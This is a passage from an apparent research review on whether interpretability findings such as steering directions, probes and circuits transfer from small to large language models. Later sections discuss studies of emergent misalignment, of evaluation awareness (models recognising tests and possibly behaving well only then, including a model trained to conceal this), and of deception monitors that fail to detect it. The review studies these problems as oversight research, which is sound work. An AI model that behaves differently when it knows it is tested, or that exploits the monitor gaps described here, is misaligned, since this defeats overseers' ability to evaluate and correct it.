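$$\mathbf{h}_T = A\mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{p}, \qquad A = P_T P_S^{+}, \qquad \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{b}_T - A\mathbf{b}_S$$

where $P_S^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. This is exact only if the small model keeps everything that the large one uses. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers in each activation vector and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a linear map from the first can reach at most 2,304 of the second's dimensions.

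A steering vector is a difference between two states, so it maps by $A$ alone:

$$(A\mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{p}) - (A\mathbf{h}'_S + \mathbf{p}) = A(\mathbf{h}_S - \mathbf{h}'_S)$$

Suppose $A$ leaves vectors unchanged and the offset $\mathbf{p}$ is (0, 10). The states (3, 1) and (1, 1) map to (3, 11) and (1, 11), so their difference is (2, 0) in both models. Adding $\mathbf{p}$ to that difference would give (2, 10), which is 79 degrees from the right direction.

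Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, and Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, leave out the offset $\mathbf{p}$ when they map a direction. Bello and colleagues add it, so all their mapped vectors share that component, whatever behaviour they are for. Steering with $\mathbf{p}$ alone would show how much of the effect comes from the offset.

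Reusing a small model's probe requires a map in the opposite direction, $\mathbf{h}_S \approx B\mathbf{h}_T + \mathbf{q}$. The probe's score is then

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (B\mathbf{h}_T + \mathbf{q}) + c = (B^\top\mathbf{w}) \cdot \mathbf{h}_T + (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{q} + c)$$

Here the offset does belong in the formula, although it only moves the threshold and doesn't change which inputs score higher.

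### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Chen and colleagues fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other. They tested the maps by building hybrids and measuring the loss on ordinary web text:

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Starts small, ends large | Starts large, ends small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
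| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 hybrid that starts in the small model predicts text about as well as the small model alone. The corresponding Gemma hybrid predicts text worse than either of its parts. Its loss is 0.76 higher than the 2B model's, so it typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the 2B model does.

They then tried to change the language in which Gemma replies. They computed a direction for each of 20 European languages in the 2B model, from paired sentences in that language and English, and mapped it into the 9B model. The prompts were in English and didn't ask for another language. These are some of the shares of replies in the intended language, for the 9B model's own direction and for the one from the 2B model:

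| Language | 9B model's own direction | Direction from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% |

The mapped direction worked more than half the time for six languages and at most 4% of the time for twelve. But a failure doesn't show that the 9B model lacks the variable. Both models have a working direction for Czech (the 2B model's succeeds 42% of the time in that model), but the map doesn't turn one into the other. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English corpus on which Chen and colleagues fitted the map. The map may have been fitted on too little Czech.

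Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well, and none outperformed the 9B model's own. The researchers suspect that the map fails on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, because the data used to fit it didn't include them. Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia-70M's activations were about as accurate on Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself.

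Bello and colleagues also mapped directions from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. In one test, they steered the 9B model with either the mapped vectors or its own while it answered two-choice questions, and recorded the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. On most tasks, the logit differences under the two sets of vectors correlated strongly across questions. Some of that correlation would exist without any steering, because the same model answers the same questions both times. The change in logit difference from the unsteered model would be a better measure.

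Their other evidence for a universal set of features is weaker. They took the 16,384 feature directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in each model and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's list to the 2B model's, pairing features by their place in the list. The remaining error was 114, far less than for random matrices. But a feature's place in the list is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the paired features to correspond. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, the 2B model's list has a norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, and fitting 3,584 coefficients per column would leave an error of about 113 even if the directions were unrelated. The random matrices probably gave a larger error only because their entries were larger.

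### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko transferred a direction across a much larger gap in model size, within the Qwen3 family. The direction comes from a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models: one describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained an autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in a single solution to a maths problem, each just before the model began to doubt its work with a word such as "Wait". At each point, Vitenko edited the description so that the solution was expected simply to continue, and measured how the rebuilt activation changed. The average change, $\mathbf{N}$, is the steering direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks makes the model check itself less, so its solutions are shorter.

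Vitenko mapped $\mathbf{N}$ into three larger models using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on about 46,700 pairs of activations per model. The table gives results on 400 maths questions. Strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation.

| Model | Strength | Accuracy before steering | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved |
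|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% |

The direction works at every size. The savings are so similar partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each larger model, choosing the value that brought its saving on development questions closest to the 1.7B model's without lowering accuracy much.

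Random directions from the 1.7B model, sent through the same maps, made solutions 3.5–7.2% longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. Vitenko also built directions the usual way, by subtracting average activations. On the 8B model, the direction found in that model saved 26.7% of tokens and the one carried over from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, so the transfer lost less than a fifth of the effect.

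Another check was less independent. Vitenko rebuilt $\mathbf{N}$ from moments of doubt in the 8B model itself and got almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96). But this version also went through the small model's autoencoder and the same fitted map, which would make the two directions similar anyway.

On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 7.0 points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones, so this side effect carries over too. That is consistent with the direction doing the same thing at each size, although the other ways of shortening solutions that Vitenko tried on these problems also seemed to lower accuracy.

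Reading the larger models' internal states was much less successful. Vitenko mapped their activations down to the 1.7B model, used its autoencoder to describe and rebuild them, and mapped the results back up. The rebuilt activations explained 0.334 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 30B model, compared with 0.632 in the 1.7B model. The scores were almost the same, 0.318 and 0.374, when the autoencoder described the 1.7B model's activations on the same text instead of the larger model's. The descriptions therefore mostly reflect the text both models read and contain little specific to the larger one.

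Without the autoencoder, the best linear map from the 1.7B model's activations explained 0.437 of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 0.500 in the 30B model's. Adding a nonlinear network raised these figures only to 0.465 and 0.512. Both kinds of map therefore left about half of the variance unexplained. A direction from the 1.7B model still worked in the larger models, so two models can share a usable variable without sharing most of the representation around it.

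### Probes across model families

A probe can also move between models without a fitted map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how its activations compare with those for a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \big(\theta(\mathbf{g}(x), \mathbf{g}(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \theta(\mathbf{g}(x), \mathbf{g}(a_k))\big)$$

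Here $\mathbf{g}$ joins the activations from all of a model's layers, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors, and $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors. Rotating a model's residual stream doesn't change these angles, and the list has $k$ numbers whatever the model's size. A probe trained on one model's list can therefore run directly on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label its outputs.

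They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% by chance. Across their tasks, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the advantage over chance that a probe had in its own model, but results varied a lot by task. For six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, probes that predict the correct answer to two-choice science questions scored 99.4% in their own model and 99.2% after transfer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the score fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, so the probes kept only 58% of their advantage. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily detect the property in the target model, so a failed transfer is poor evidence that the target lacks the information.

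Joining all the layers avoids having to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the correspondence instead. They predict layer $\ell$ of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_\ell = F\Big(W \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}(x)\,\mathbf{h}_j\Big)$$

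The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ depend on the input, $W$ translates between the two sets of coordinates, and $F$ is a small nonlinear network. The map was trained on 42 ordered pairs of models with one to eight billion parameters. Early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers mostly matched late layers, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers in the other model. Keeping only the single best layer made the predictions considerably worse. A mechanism in layer 4 of a small model may therefore have no single counterpart layer in a large model.

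The learned map was less helpful for applying a small model's probe to a large model. At detecting a model's wrong answers to trivia questions, the probe scored 0.658 with the learned map and 0.654 with a map that pairs layers by relative depth (chance is 0.5). The gain was larger when applying a large model's probe to a small model, where the score rose from 0.664 to 0.693.

### Swapping a variable between models

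Stitching has a poor record as a measure of similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could be highly accurate when stitched together at layers far apart, provided that the sending layer was later in its network than the receiving layer was in its own. They suspected that the stitch was producing different activations that happened to give the right answers, instead of reproducing those the receiving layers normally get. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports the same problem when researchers train a stitch to get answers right, and examines training it to match the second network's activations directly. Chen and colleagues, Bello and colleagues and Vitenko all trained their maps between language models to match activations, which is the safer method.

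Smith and colleagues found that a stitch can also rely on cues that neither network had learned to use, a problem that *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) takes up. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if a stitch works in both directions, and that the reverse stitch will often fail because layers discard information.

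*Model Alignment Search* avoids some of these problems because it swaps only one variable between networks and leaves the rest of the activation alone. To move the variable from network $S$ into network $T$, it computes

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = Q_T^{-1}\big(P_0 Q_T\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + P_1 Q_S\mathbf{h}_{\text{donor}}\big)$$

where $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are the two networks' rotations, $P_1$ keeps the variable's dimensions and $P_0$ keeps the others. This is the interchange intervention of distributed alignment search, except that the donor activation comes from another network.

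A stitch replaces the whole activation, so for each answer it needs to produce only one state that leads the second network to that answer. It can also use dimensions that the first network never uses. The swap has to work alongside the rest of the second network's activation. Its training also includes swaps within each network, which discourages it from using irrelevant dimensions. In recurrent networks that count up to 20 symbols, a stitch was almost perfect even when it could pass on only two dimensions of information, while the swap needed about four.

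The stricter test can distinguish between networks that all seem to store a number. Grant, who introduced it, trained some networks to repeat a count, others to give its remainder after division by four, and others to round it to a multiple of three. A single number variable fitted well within each network, but swapping that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Swapping is also a harder test than steering, because a steering vector changes the activations in the same way for every input, while a swap has to transfer the right value for each donor input. For indirect object identification, a swap would have to carry "John" or "Mary" from GPT-2 small into a larger model, depending on which name the donor sentence repeats.

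### How much a successful transfer proves

Like Congruity, all of these methods need activations from the large model. A fitted map is also very flexible, though far less so than the maps that can match any algorithm to any network. For the map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, $A$ has more than eight million entries. Least squares maps a direction in the small model to whatever varied with it in the large model on the fitting text. This relationship is a correlation, and the steering experiment then tests whether the mapped direction has the same effect.

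The test is most convincing when the text used to fit the map is unrelated to the behaviour. Vitenko fitted the maps partly on reasoning traces, with many of the activations taken at paragraph breaks, so the fitting data probably included moments of doubt from both models. The data had no labels for doubt, but the maps would have worked less well for a behaviour missing from the text, as apparently happened with Czech in the map between the Gemma models.

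The strength of steering has to be set again in each model, because the map between models may preserve the direction of an effect but doesn't preserve its size. Trying several strengths gives the transferred direction more chances to work, so a control direction should be tried at the same number of strengths. All the steering results here come from pairs of models within one family, which share a tokenizer and similar training data. Bello and colleagues leave open whether directions from a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion parameters, and whether transfer works across families.

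Random directions are a fairly weak control, because a model barely reacts to most of them. A stricter control is a direction built from the same data with the labels shuffled. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found that a shuffled-label direction changed a 70-billion-parameter model's behaviour more than the transferred direction did. As another control, researchers can use some behaviours to choose the map, the layers and the rule for setting the steering strength, then report every result on held-out behaviours, including the failures. The language experiment comes close to this, because it used one map for 20 languages.

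A direction found in the target model is a baseline for judging a transferred one. The transferred Greek direction failed although the 9B model's own worked, which suggests a fault in the map or a difference between the models. Both Hungarian directions failed, so this result is weak evidence about transfer. The transferred French direction worked far better than the model's own, so a model's own direction isn't an upper limit and may just be a poor estimate.

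Even a perfect transfer tests only how later layers respond to a direction, and those layers may also respond in ways the test doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. When they mapped the feature into GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head, but it also appeared to switch on attention, which it had not been seen to do in the smaller model.

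Transfer is even weaker evidence of how a model computes the variable. A direction for "John is the repeated name" could carry over perfectly from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B, although the larger model's circuit includes duplicate-token heads and the smaller one's does not. Someone who had tested only the direction could not predict what removing those heads does.

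## Which safety claims a small-model study can support

Every test described so far, from comparing circuits to transferring directions, requires measurements on the large model. Researchers who test chemicals on animals have the same difficulty. They use rats because they can't experiment on people, but results in rats apply to people only if the two species are alike in the ways that matter. Checking this seems to require the experiments on people that the rats were meant to replace. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

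*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) attributes the circle to Steel and to earlier work by Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, and reduces it to a simple case. Suppose experiments on population A show that X causes Z and Z causes Y. Before concluding that X also causes Y in population B, we would like to know that B has the same chain. But if we knew that, we would already know that X causes Y in B and would not need the experiments on A.

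If we assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, extrapolation is easiest to justify when we know least about the target, because we then know of the fewest differences. Trott describes this problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Under this assumption, someone who knew almost nothing about a large model's internals would have little reason not to apply small-model findings to it.

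### Comparing only the stages that might differ

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats but, as far as researchers could tell, not in mice. People exposed to them get liver cancer more often, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the kind of mutation found in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without giving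 aflatoxin to people.

According to Steel, it may also be enough to compare a single late stage if every effect of the cause has to pass through that bottleneck. If the poison changes the bottleneck in both species, any differences at earlier stages evidently didn't stop the effect from reaching it.

The method supports a rather weak conclusion. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out the theorem behind it. If the animal's mechanism contains no pathways that work against each other, and at least some members of the target population have an undisrupted version of that mechanism, then the cause promotes the effect in the target population too. Russo objects that this establishes an effect, not a mechanism, because several mechanisms could produce the same probabilities.

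Khosrowi doubts that the method works for interventions that nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would in another. Existing data from the second region can't show whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them, because nobody there has any nets. Khosrowi suggests asking people there how they would use the nets, or testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes.

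### Whether this works for neural networks

Neural networks are easier to compare than animals in one respect. Anyone with a model's weights can intervene at any stage, as often as they like, without harming anybody, so they can test what an intervention does instead of guessing.

However, the shortcut works badly because no single head or MLP block is a bottleneck. Each one can affect the logits directly through the residual stream. All effects do pass through the residual stream after the last layer, but comparing two models there amounts to comparing their answers.

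The condition about opposing pathways also fails in the best-known circuit, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where name mover heads and copy suppression heads push the right name's logit in opposite directions. Even if we found both kinds of head in a larger model, we would not know which has the greater effect there or whether they still oppose each other, since in Pythia they mostly do not.

Researchers also have to know where differences are likely. Toxicologists learned that metabolism often varies between species by comparing many of them. Comparisons of language models have produced a shorter list of likely differences, including the type of attention, the layer in which information first appears and the number of backup heads.

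Comparing a few stages can still save work, mainly by showing that a circuit doesn't transfer. If S-inhibition heads have no effect on a larger model's name movers, the larger model doesn't have GPT-2 small's circuit, and there is no need to trace the remaining stages. If they do have an effect, the untested stages may still differ.

### Five claims about a large model

Someone might use a small-model study to support any of these claims:

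1. The large model has the mechanism.
2. A monitor built on the mechanism will work in the large model.
3. Altering the mechanism will change the large model's behaviour.
4. The mechanism is the whole cause of the behaviour.
5. The large model lacks some dangerous mechanism.

Different safety claims need different evidence. For example, a monitor can work in a larger model whose mechanism differs from the small model's, and a mechanism can be present in a model without being the whole cause of any behavior.

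### Whether the large model has the mechanism

The claim that a large model uses the same mechanism as a small one needs the strictest criteria, either causal abstraction with a restricted class of maps or a comparison of what the heads in each circuit do. Neither similar behaviour nor matching features is enough. The remaining check is to run the same interventions on the large model, at the level of detail the claim specifies.

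Much recent work on safety-relevant traits concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical advice might express a wish for power. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closest to comparing mechanisms. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions.

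They then copied the outputs of those three heads from one version into another. On average, the copied outputs had 59–119% of the effect that the receiving version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to have a similar function in all three versions. But all three started from the same weights, which is why "head 1 of layer 21" refers to the corresponding head in each. The experiment provides no evidence about a model of another size, where the heads would have to be matched by function.

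Researchers disagree about how much misaligned models share, even when the models are the same size. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets have nearly the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two 32-billion-parameter models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure computer code were unrelated (−0.04). A claim that a large model has "the misalignment mechanism" would therefore have to specify the training data as well as the model.

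### Whether a monitor will work there

A monitor has to give correct readings, but it doesn't matter why they are correct. The relevant criterion is whether probes transfer, which can be checked by measuring the monitor's misses and false alarms on labelled examples from the large model. For some traits, the main difficulty is getting those labels.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one of those traits. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied linear probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that awareness rises with size as a power law. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend.

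Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and found no such law. For each model, Manek built a probe at every layer and kept the best one. The table gives that probe's AUROC (0.5 is chance), the depth of its layer as a share of the whole model, and the model's accuracy when simply asked whether a prompt was a test:

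| Model | AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

The probe on Qwen2.5-14B was apparently detecting vocabulary. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and the probe reads the activations that enter a layer. At the first layer, these are only the embeddings of separate tokens, which the model has not yet combined. Manek suggests instead that larger models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more abstractly, so that it is readable from early layers. If the probe was detecting vocabulary, the 3B and 14B models have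 nearly the same score for different reasons, and neither score shows that the model recognised a test.

The choice of layers matters for deception monitors too. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. Its designs range from a linear probe to a small transformer, and those that combine layers read six of them, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. For evaluation awareness, that range would miss the best layer in five of Manek's six Qwen and Gemma models that peak near either end, though other layers might still provide enough of the signal. The settings worked across several models, which is evidence that the method for building a probe carries over, but not that a probe trained on one model works in another.

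The same distinction applies to persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as "evil". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers compute them automatically from a description of the trait, by subtracting averages as they do for other steering vectors. They can then monitor or suppress the trait. Because they repeat the procedure in each model, success in a small and a large model shows that the procedure works in both, but the vectors might still affect different later components in each.

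It is also unclear whether persona vectors track emergent misalignment. The study that introduced them found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly, but Li and colleagues dispute that this explains the misalignment. In their fine-tuned models, answers were less evil the further a prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The pattern disappeared when they prompted a model to act evil instead of fine-tuning it. A vector computed from prompted behaviour might therefore be a poor monitor for behaviour that comes from fine-tuning.

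Researchers can't easily check a monitor for evaluation awareness against a model's written output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The best probe in each model separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score on a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model's output mentioned being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

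Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The symbol was meant to label these cases without relying on the model to say it was being tested. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods, all built on the original Qwen3.5-27B, consistently beat chance.

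This result is discouraging because a fine-tuned copy of the same model should be about the easiest target. The labels may partly explain it. When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the symbol, the model added § to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, which were also tests. The symbol may partly track exam-style formatting, in which case a good awareness probe would score too low.

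### Whether altering it will change behaviour there

Only interventions can support the claim that a mechanism found in a small model is also present in a larger one. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), all three pairs of ordinary language models had measurably similar representations, but transferring activations changed the receiving model's output in only one pair. Mistral-7B had some of the best similarity results but showed no effect.

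Checking the large model means making the change there, comparing it with random changes of the same size, and measuring the effect on unrelated abilities. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows why the random changes matter. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families, with one to three billion parameters, on insecure code, and counted how many of their 115 answers to non-coding questions contained code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions removed it from clearly fewer.

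Syed then used fitted linear maps to move each direction into the other three models. In six of the twelve cases, the mapped direction removed code from 13 to 46 answers. From Qwen to Llama, it worked nearly as well as Llama's own direction. But in all six cases, at least one kind of control direction had a comparable effect. The experiment therefore shows that these models' behavior is easy to disrupt, though without the controls it would have looked like good evidence for a shared mechanism.

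A transferred change can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Li and colleagues took the direction they had found in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from the version trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, even though both versions had the same architecture, size and starting weights.

An effect found in a small model may have the same sign in a larger one but a different size. Heidari and colleagues steered the Olmo3 reasoning models towards evaluation awareness and scored, from 0 to 3, how much they talked about being tested. The largest increase was about 0.7 points in the 7B model and 0.2 in the 32B model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but someone who had tuned the intervention on the smaller model would have overestimated its effect on the larger one.

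Training a mechanism out of a model may also change the mechanisms around it. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year. Nearly everyone gained at first, but landowners then needed faster harvests, so they rented machines and stopped hiring the poorer villagers. A correct account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict these effects. Similarly, a circuit diagram of a model before fine-tuning may be out of date afterwards, so researchers have to examine the model again.

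### Whether it is the whole cause

Showing that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour is much easier than showing that nothing else does. The second claim requires a complete circuit, one that includes every part of the model that contributes to the behaviour. Tests of completeness should include removing the sets of parts most likely to reveal a missing part. In the large model, researchers would have to remove the mechanism together with any backups and check whether any of the behaviour remains, on both the original prompts and new ones.

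Haseeb and Tahir did part of this in their 3B models. They replaced the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model and measured how often the answers were misaligned:

| Version | Unchanged | Five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though each figure in the first two columns comes from only nine prompts with 16 answers each. They are not the whole cause in any version, and in the medical version more than half of the misalignment remained.

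If a mechanism accounts for only part of a behaviour in a small model, there is no reason to expect it to account for all of it in a larger one, and it may well account for less. Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to use more components for the same task, so a behaviour has more ways to persist when a few are removed. This matters most when a developer wants to declare a problem fixed. A repair that removes 75% of a behaviour in a small model is useful, but it doesn't show that the large model is safe.

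### Whether the large model lacks a dangerous mechanism

No comparison between a small model and a larger one can show that the larger one has no additional mechanisms, however closely the two match on the mechanisms compared. The larger model may have something that the smaller one never learned, and a search for counterparts of the smaller model's mechanisms will not find it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for emergent misalignment by fine-tuning 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Each test was run with two random seeds. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. GPT-4o also became significantly more misaligned in a separate test. Of the other open models, three became misaligned with one seed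 and seven with neither. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size at 0.67, although the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate and the few largest models account for most of the correlation.

Someone who had studied only models of up to 30 billion parameters could reasonably have concluded that insecure code is fairly harmless. That conclusion would have depended on the data and the measure as well as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 open models became misaligned. Syed found large effects of insecure code in models of one to three billion parameters by counting stray code instead of harmful statements.

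The only useful check is to search the large model itself, and researchers must also show that the search could have succeeded. They can do this by planting a known mechanism in a copy of the model and seeing whether their methods find it. Donnelly and colleagues tried this with evaluation awareness, and their methods failed to find it. If the same methods found nothing in an unmodified model, that would therefore be very little evidence that evaluation awareness was absent.

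### Nine successes out of nine

Testing more small models helps less than one might expect. Suppose a finding holds in all nine models that researchers have tried, and let $p$ be the share of models in which it fails. If the nine are independent random draws, the chance of nine successes is $(1-p)^9$. The largest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

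$$(1-p)^9 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

Nine successes in nine models are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in more than a quarter of models. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Models from one family also aren't independent draws, since they share an architecture and data, so nine Pythia models provide less evidence than nine independent models would.

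The calculation applies only to further models from the same population, so its limit doesn't cover a larger model. Schreiber and Goldstein's results include such a case. None of their nine open models with at most 120 billion parameters became misaligned on insecure code with both seeds. By the formula, at most 28% of such models should do so, but two of the three larger open models became misaligned with both seeds.

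### How far these studies are from current models

This table lists what each group compared and the sizes of the models:

| Study | Trait | Parameters | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | Emergent misalignment | 3 billion | Attention heads |
| Syed | Emergent misalignment | 1–3 billion | Directions and their effects |
| Li and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | 14–32 billion | Behaviour, and directions at 32 billion |
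| Schreiber and Goldstein | Emergent misalignment | 4–671 billion | Behaviour |
| *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* | Evaluation awareness | 0.27–70 billion | Probe scores |
| Manek | Evaluation awareness | 0.5–32 billion | Probe scores and behaviour |
| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness | 7–49 billion | Probe scores and steering |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Evaluation awareness | 27 billion | Readouts against a planted label |

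None of the studies traced a mechanism for either trait in a small model and then tested it in a large one. The only study that compared individual components used a single model size, and the study with the widest range of sizes measured only behaviour.

The developers of the most capable current models don't publish parameter counts or release the weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap in size is between those models and the ones in the table. The gap in ability is certainly large. DeepSeek-V3.1, the biggest model in the table, dates from 2025, and most of the others have less than a tenth as many parameters.

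For leading commercial models, the public evidence is mostly behavioural. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus, both since superseded. When testers asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model said unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness was declining. The figures don't show whether version 4.6 recognised the tests at the time or only when asked.

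*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current interpretability methods are hard to scale to frontier models. It adds that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, but that hardly anyone has tested this.

### Small models as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers would say this is the wrong standard, because a small model is useful if it suggests what to look for. LaFollette and Shanks similarly distinguished animal models that suggest hypotheses about humans from those that are supposed to share the human causal mechanism, and were far more critical of the second use. *Evaluating animal models* calls this division influential but flawed, and proposes one based on scientific practice. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) praises Steel's method but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed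 without it.

*Exemplary and Surrogate Models* draws a distinction that suits language models better, between using a model as an example of a broad group and using it as a stand-in for a specific target. Biologists use zebrafish as an example of vertebrates in general, but often use rats as a stand-in for humans. GPT-2 small works well as an example because its IOI circuit shows a previously unknown way for a transformer to keep track of names. Using it as a stand-in for a particular commercial model requires much more evidence.

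Partial transfer is useful for deciding where to look first in a larger model. The three heads that Haseeb and Tahir found are in layers 18 and 21 of a 36-layer model. Someone studying a larger Qwen2.5 model could start with heads a little past the middle, which might save a good deal of compute and would waste only one experiment if the guess were wrong.

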